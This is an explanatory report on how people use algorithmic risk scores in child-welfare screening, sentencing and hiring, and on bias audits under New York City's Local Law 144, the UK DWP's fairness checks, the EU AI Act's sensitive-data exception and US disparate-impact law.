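Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. They had good reasons not to follow it mechanically. State law required them to investigate some allegations against families with no history, and barred them from investigating others however high the score. In the previous year, the agency had also already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

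Yet teams that saw the score chose better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was also much lower when the team had the tool.

The score probably helped by summarizing a family's history, which left teams more attention for the new allegation. Notes from the meetings offer modest support for this. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children, and about 4 points more likely to use words that separated past events from new ones. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

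Grimon and Mills then simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under this rule, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated more often than when workers decided on their own. Even under assumptions that favored it, the rule did not clearly reduce harm more than workers with the score did. As in Allegheny, people limited a disparity that using the score alone would have created.

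This is good evidence that a score can help people without replacing them, but it comes from one mostly white county that investigates about 30% of reports, compared with a national average of about 50%. The research is also part of a wider program led by the developers of the Allegheny tool.

Other counties have had different results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. The score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

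Because of a technical limitation, teams in a large western county could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk families. It had no clear effect on investigations of higher-risk families, and its influence faded over time.

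### Judges with risk scores

Judges in Virginia received scores that predicted whether a convicted person would offend again. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

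One reason was that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such departures as a sign that judges had other aims, and they detected no gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Leniency to the young is reasonable if a judge thinks that young people deserve less blame, though it is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime.

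Other departures are harder to defend. Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In Kentucky, judges given bail recommendations rejected lenient ones more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial gaps in pretrial release grew. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gaps also grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so the benefits of leniency went disproportionately to white defendants.

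### What changes how people use a score

The hotline workers had several advantages over the judges. Their main goal, protecting children, was close to what the model predicted, whereas judges also have to consider blame when they set a sentence. The workers had information about the new allegation that the model lacked, so it was clear what they could add. In Colorado, they also had to agree as a team, which may have restrained individual biases. Larger teams there had better results on some measures of equality, but the county did not assign team sizes at random. No study has varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

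The clearest evidence that procedure matters comes from Allegheny's default. Before the tool, screeners investigated 58% of the cases that would have met the threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But among the highest-scoring reports, more investigations ended without a child being removed within six months, although some of those families may have received useful help.

Evidence on whether explaining a model's output helps users is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations misled users, and others in which very complicated explanations made the model seem less accurate. In a study of Facebook's news feed, explanations helped people understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation, and the researchers could not tell whether one would have exposed the software fault or discouraged workers from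 opening the original records.

The same review found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. This suggests that asking staff to justify decisions could help, but the Allegheny and Colorado studies did not test written reasons for overrides or isolate the effect of training. Colorado taught workers with examples, including a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate despite a low score. Every team had this training, so the trial can't show how much it contributed.

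Fraud examiners may be more likely than hotline staff to over-rely on a score, because they often have little information beyond the records the model has already used. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that agencies should use pilots and audits to study how examiners respond to scores, as well as the model's accuracy. A benefits office could study these responses by hiding the score in a random share of cases, as Colorado did, and comparing how often staff clear honest people in each group with and without the score.

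## Required audits and the legal limits on remedies

Most of the tests described so far happened because journalists, researchers or an unusually open agency decided to run them. But since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers in the city from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The law applies to city agencies as well as private employers.

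An employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but doesn't have to compare them by age or disability.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

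The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is their selection rate divided by that of white applicants, or 0.84.

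Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. People usually compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold from the "four-fifths rule" in federal employment guidelines. The guidelines generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to justify an investigation. The threshold is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law.

A small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such noisy results but leaves the smallest groups unchecked.

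The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so it does not measure whether the people selected were qualified. It also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The invented benefits office flags 35% of group A and 25% of group B. If the auditor counts people who were not flagged, the ratio is 65/75 = 0.87 and the model passes the four-fifths rule, but if the auditor counts people who were flagged, the ratio is 25/35 = 0.71 and it fails. An agency that borrows this rule should choose the outcome before it sees the results.

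For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 520 of 1,000 applicants in group A score above it, and 480 of 1,000 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 140 of them come from group A and 60 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

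### Few audits, with many gaps

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits as if they were applying for jobs. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates.

These low numbers do not prove that most employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can buy the same software and only one will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

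Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because an audit that reports ratios for a dozen or more combinations of race and sex has many chances to include a low one.

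Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 30% (45 of 150), and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.27.

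Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where every missing applicant belongs to one group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tools they covered. The city allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one auditor used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores. Random scores will usually be similar across groups even if the tool's own scores are not.

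### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies whose published audits the city's consumer department had already reviewed, finding only one problem.

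The city relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants seldom know that a tool assessed them. When state auditors made test complaints through the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the consumer department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of the bias audits that the law requires.

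The consumer department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Its general approach has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear whether this change extends to Local Law 144.

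### Tools that pass overall but fail in particular jobs

Even a complete and honest audit can miss a large disparity if it combines different jobs. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the largest study of this problem, gave the example of a model that favors one group for warehouse jobs and disadvantages it for finance jobs (Dunham, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). With invented numbers, it might look like this:

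| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games and trains a model for each client on how its current employees play. The study calculates the same ratio as a city audit under Local Law 144, but it doesn't review an actual audit because its data end before the law took effect.

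Across jobs combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratios were about 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers then examined each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates.

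If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, almost 41,000 more applications would have advanced. Grouping jobs by type did not reveal the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but one position in six had an adverse impact.

The result is also evidence about fairness constraints. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers who inspected seven of its models confirmed that the training process limited adverse impact. The limit applied to the training data, and later applicants for a particular job may have differed from the people in that data. The researchers do not yet know why the disparities arose, according to Stanford University (2026).

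About 60% of applicants in the study did not give their race, and nobody measured how well applicants would have done the job, so the gaps do not prove that the models rejected better candidates. Under federal guidelines, adverse impact is measured separately for each job and is enough to begin an investigation. But Local Law 144 allows a vendor to pool data from several employers, and the city's own example does so. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position instead. Small employers would then often have too few applicants for a reliable result, so a sensible audit would report both the pooled ratio and the ratio for each position.

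An audit of one tool also can't show what happens to people who are screened by similar tools wherever they apply. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than expected by chance.

### An agency that assesses itself

Public agencies often do their own checks. City & State (2026) reported that state auditors criticized New York City for relying on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does much more than list its tools, but it still chooses the tests, judges the results and decides what to publish.

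In February 2024 the UK Department for Work and Pensions analyzed the fairness of its model for Universal Credit advances and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected. It did not analyze race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy. The public learned of the disparities only in December 2024, when The Guardian reported on documents that the department had released under freedom of information law. The department had earlier stated that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination. It withheld details such as which age groups the model selected too often, arguing that fraudsters could use them.

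The department kept using the model, which it considered reasonable and proportionate because staff make every decision and because fraud and error cost billions of pounds a year. Both reasons matter, but neither shows that the disparities were necessary. A version with smaller disparities might have found as much fraud, but the department published no comparison that would show whether it could.

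Self-assessment had some effect. The department published its analysis for 2024–25, and the nationality gap it found was one reason for retraining the model. The department can also compare the model's selections with a random control group of claims, which few agencies can do.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police that the force had broken this duty in its use of live facial recognition, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force from taking those steps. However, the duty does not set a maximum gap between groups or require an outside auditor.

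In November 2026, DWP described to MPs a limited live test of its model for choosing Universal Credit claims to review. A small test reduces the harm a bad model can do, but it also makes bias harder to detect. Suppose the model selects 500 claims, 50 of them from people in one ethnic group. If half of those 50 are correctly selected, chance alone could move the measured precision by about 14 percentage points in either direction. If only one in five people had answered the department's optional equality questions, it would have data on just ten of the 50. DWP would need either a larger test or a better source of data on claimants before expanding the model.

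### Permission to use sensitive data in Europe

Measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires some information about ethnicity. European data protection law prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an agency can test for gaps by sex or age more easily.

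The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for finding and correcting bias. In its original form, Article 10(5) applied only to providers, the organizations that develop an AI system or have one developed, and only to systems the act classes as high-risk. These include tools that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, and tools that screen job applicants. A provider may use special-category data if this is strictly necessary and it meets these conditions:

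- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and applies strong security, including pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the provider keeps records of it.
- No other organization receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
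- The provider records why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

These conditions are easier to meet with some remedies than with others. A developer can use ethnicity data to re-weight the training data or enforce a fairness constraint during training, then delete it, because the finished model does not need it. Group-specific thresholds require knowing every new person's group for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with deletion. EU equality law would be another obstacle to such thresholds, because it counts less favorable treatment based on ethnic origin as direct discrimination, with only narrow exceptions.

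The ban on access by other organizations protects people whose records might otherwise spread, but makes independent checks harder. Outside auditors may have to send their tests to the agency and rely on the totals it returns, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, extended the exception to deployers (the organizations that use a system) and to systems that are not high-risk. This helps a city that buys a model and wants to test it on its own residents. The European Commission had proposed relaxing the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the final version kept "strictly necessary".

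The same package delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as benefits and hiring, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. People scored by systems for uses such as benefits and hiring will have to rely on existing equality and data protection law for 16 more months before the new duties to check training data for bias apply.

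Once the rules apply, many public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the act encourages agencies to involve affected groups "where appropriate" but doesn't require it.

Britain is no longer bound by these rules, but its Data Protection Act 2018 already lets organizations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment. They may not use this exception to make decisions about individuals. DWP's difficulty is therefore mainly that too few people answer its equality questions.

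### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by requiring a higher score from women. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification.

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), after a power company required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would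 serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

A remedy for disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. The risk is greatest for group-specific thresholds, because two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race or sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. American employers can therefore make little use of Cruz and Hardt's finding that group thresholds performed at least as well as every other method.

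Outside employment, the Constitution limits the remedies public agencies can use. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly tailored means. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions under this standard. It is unclear whether Oregon's race-specific thresholds for scoring child-abuse reports would have survived strict scrutiny.

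Remedies that act before anyone receives a score are usually legally safer. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates had done well. The city could discard the results only if it had strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

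| Remedy | Use of race or sex | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the target, as in the hospital study | None in the model; used only to test the results | Lowest |
| Dropping an input that acts as a proxy | None in the model; used only to test the results | Low if the input adds little |
| Re-weighting or a constraint in training | Used in training, not in decisions | Uncertain |
| Separate thresholds | Used in every decision | Highest; banned for employment tests |

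The legality of re-weighting is uncertain because developers use race to shape the model but then apply the same model to every applicant. A court could see this as the fair design that *Ricci* allows or as an attempt to produce a chosen racial result. Changing what the model predicts is easiest to defend when there is a reason unrelated to race. For example, the IRS could justify predicting unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits because the change would help it find more unpaid tax per audit, whatever the effect on the racial gap.

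The motive for changing a system's inputs can matter even when the new inputs are neutral. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organizations that receive federal money against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria chosen to favor or disadvantage a racial group or one sex. An agency that replaces an input should therefore record why the new one predicts the outcome better or serves the program's purpose.

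### The federal retreat and the state laws that remain

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

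In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The change affects police forces and courts that the department funds. Private individuals have been unable to sue under the disparate-impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so only the government could enforce them. A defendant who thinks a court's risk score puts Black people at an unjustified disadvantage can still bring a constitutional claim, but must prove that officials intended to discriminate.

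An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII. They now have to do so without the EEOC's help, and often without the data it could demand from employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker is suing Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 positions. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. In June 2026 the judge was also considering whether Workday could be liable under California law.

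Several states have kept or strengthened their own rules:

- Illinois has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.
- California's employment regulations have applied expressly to automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the data for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count for or against them in a case.
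- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that also cover housing and lending.

California's regulators have since increased their scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). But state laws generally can't govern a federal agency such as the IRS, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In the order, he criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming it might force models to give false results.

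### The case for the retreat and the case against it

Executive Order 14281 argues that disparate-impact liability makes employers consider race to protect themselves. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal numbers may quietly adjust its standards until the numbers match, which is disparate treatment of the people who lose out. Justice Antonin Scalia similarly warned in *Ricci* that the doctrine might conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

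The conflicts between fairness definitions partly support this argument. The invented benefits office has equal error rates for both groups but fails the four-fifths rule on flags because the groups' base rates differ. A regulator who treated every such gap as discrimination would push agencies toward demographic parity, even where this meant checking more honest people in one group and missing more errors in the other.

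Defenders of disparate impact reply that the law does not require equal numbers. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing but said that a statistical disparity is not enough by itself. The plaintiff must show that a specific policy caused the disparity, and the defendant can try to justify the policy.

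They also argue that a ban on intentional discrimination does little to address bias in models. Nobody appears to have intended the hospital algorithm to underestimate Black patients' needs, and it didn't use race. A patient who had to prove intent would probably lose, even though a better label greatly reduced the disparity. Disparate-impact law is designed for this situation because the test is whether a less harmful alternative would work as well. Developers can often find out easily by training several models and comparing them, which is much harder to do with human decision makers.

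The argument against liability is therefore strongest where officials or courts treat a numerical gap as proof of discrimination, and weakest where an organization refuses to use a better alternative. But an organization may act before a court decides which situation applies. A cautious employer could settle a weak case or adjust its numbers to avoid the cost of a trial, while one that faces no federal enforcement has less reason to look for a better model.
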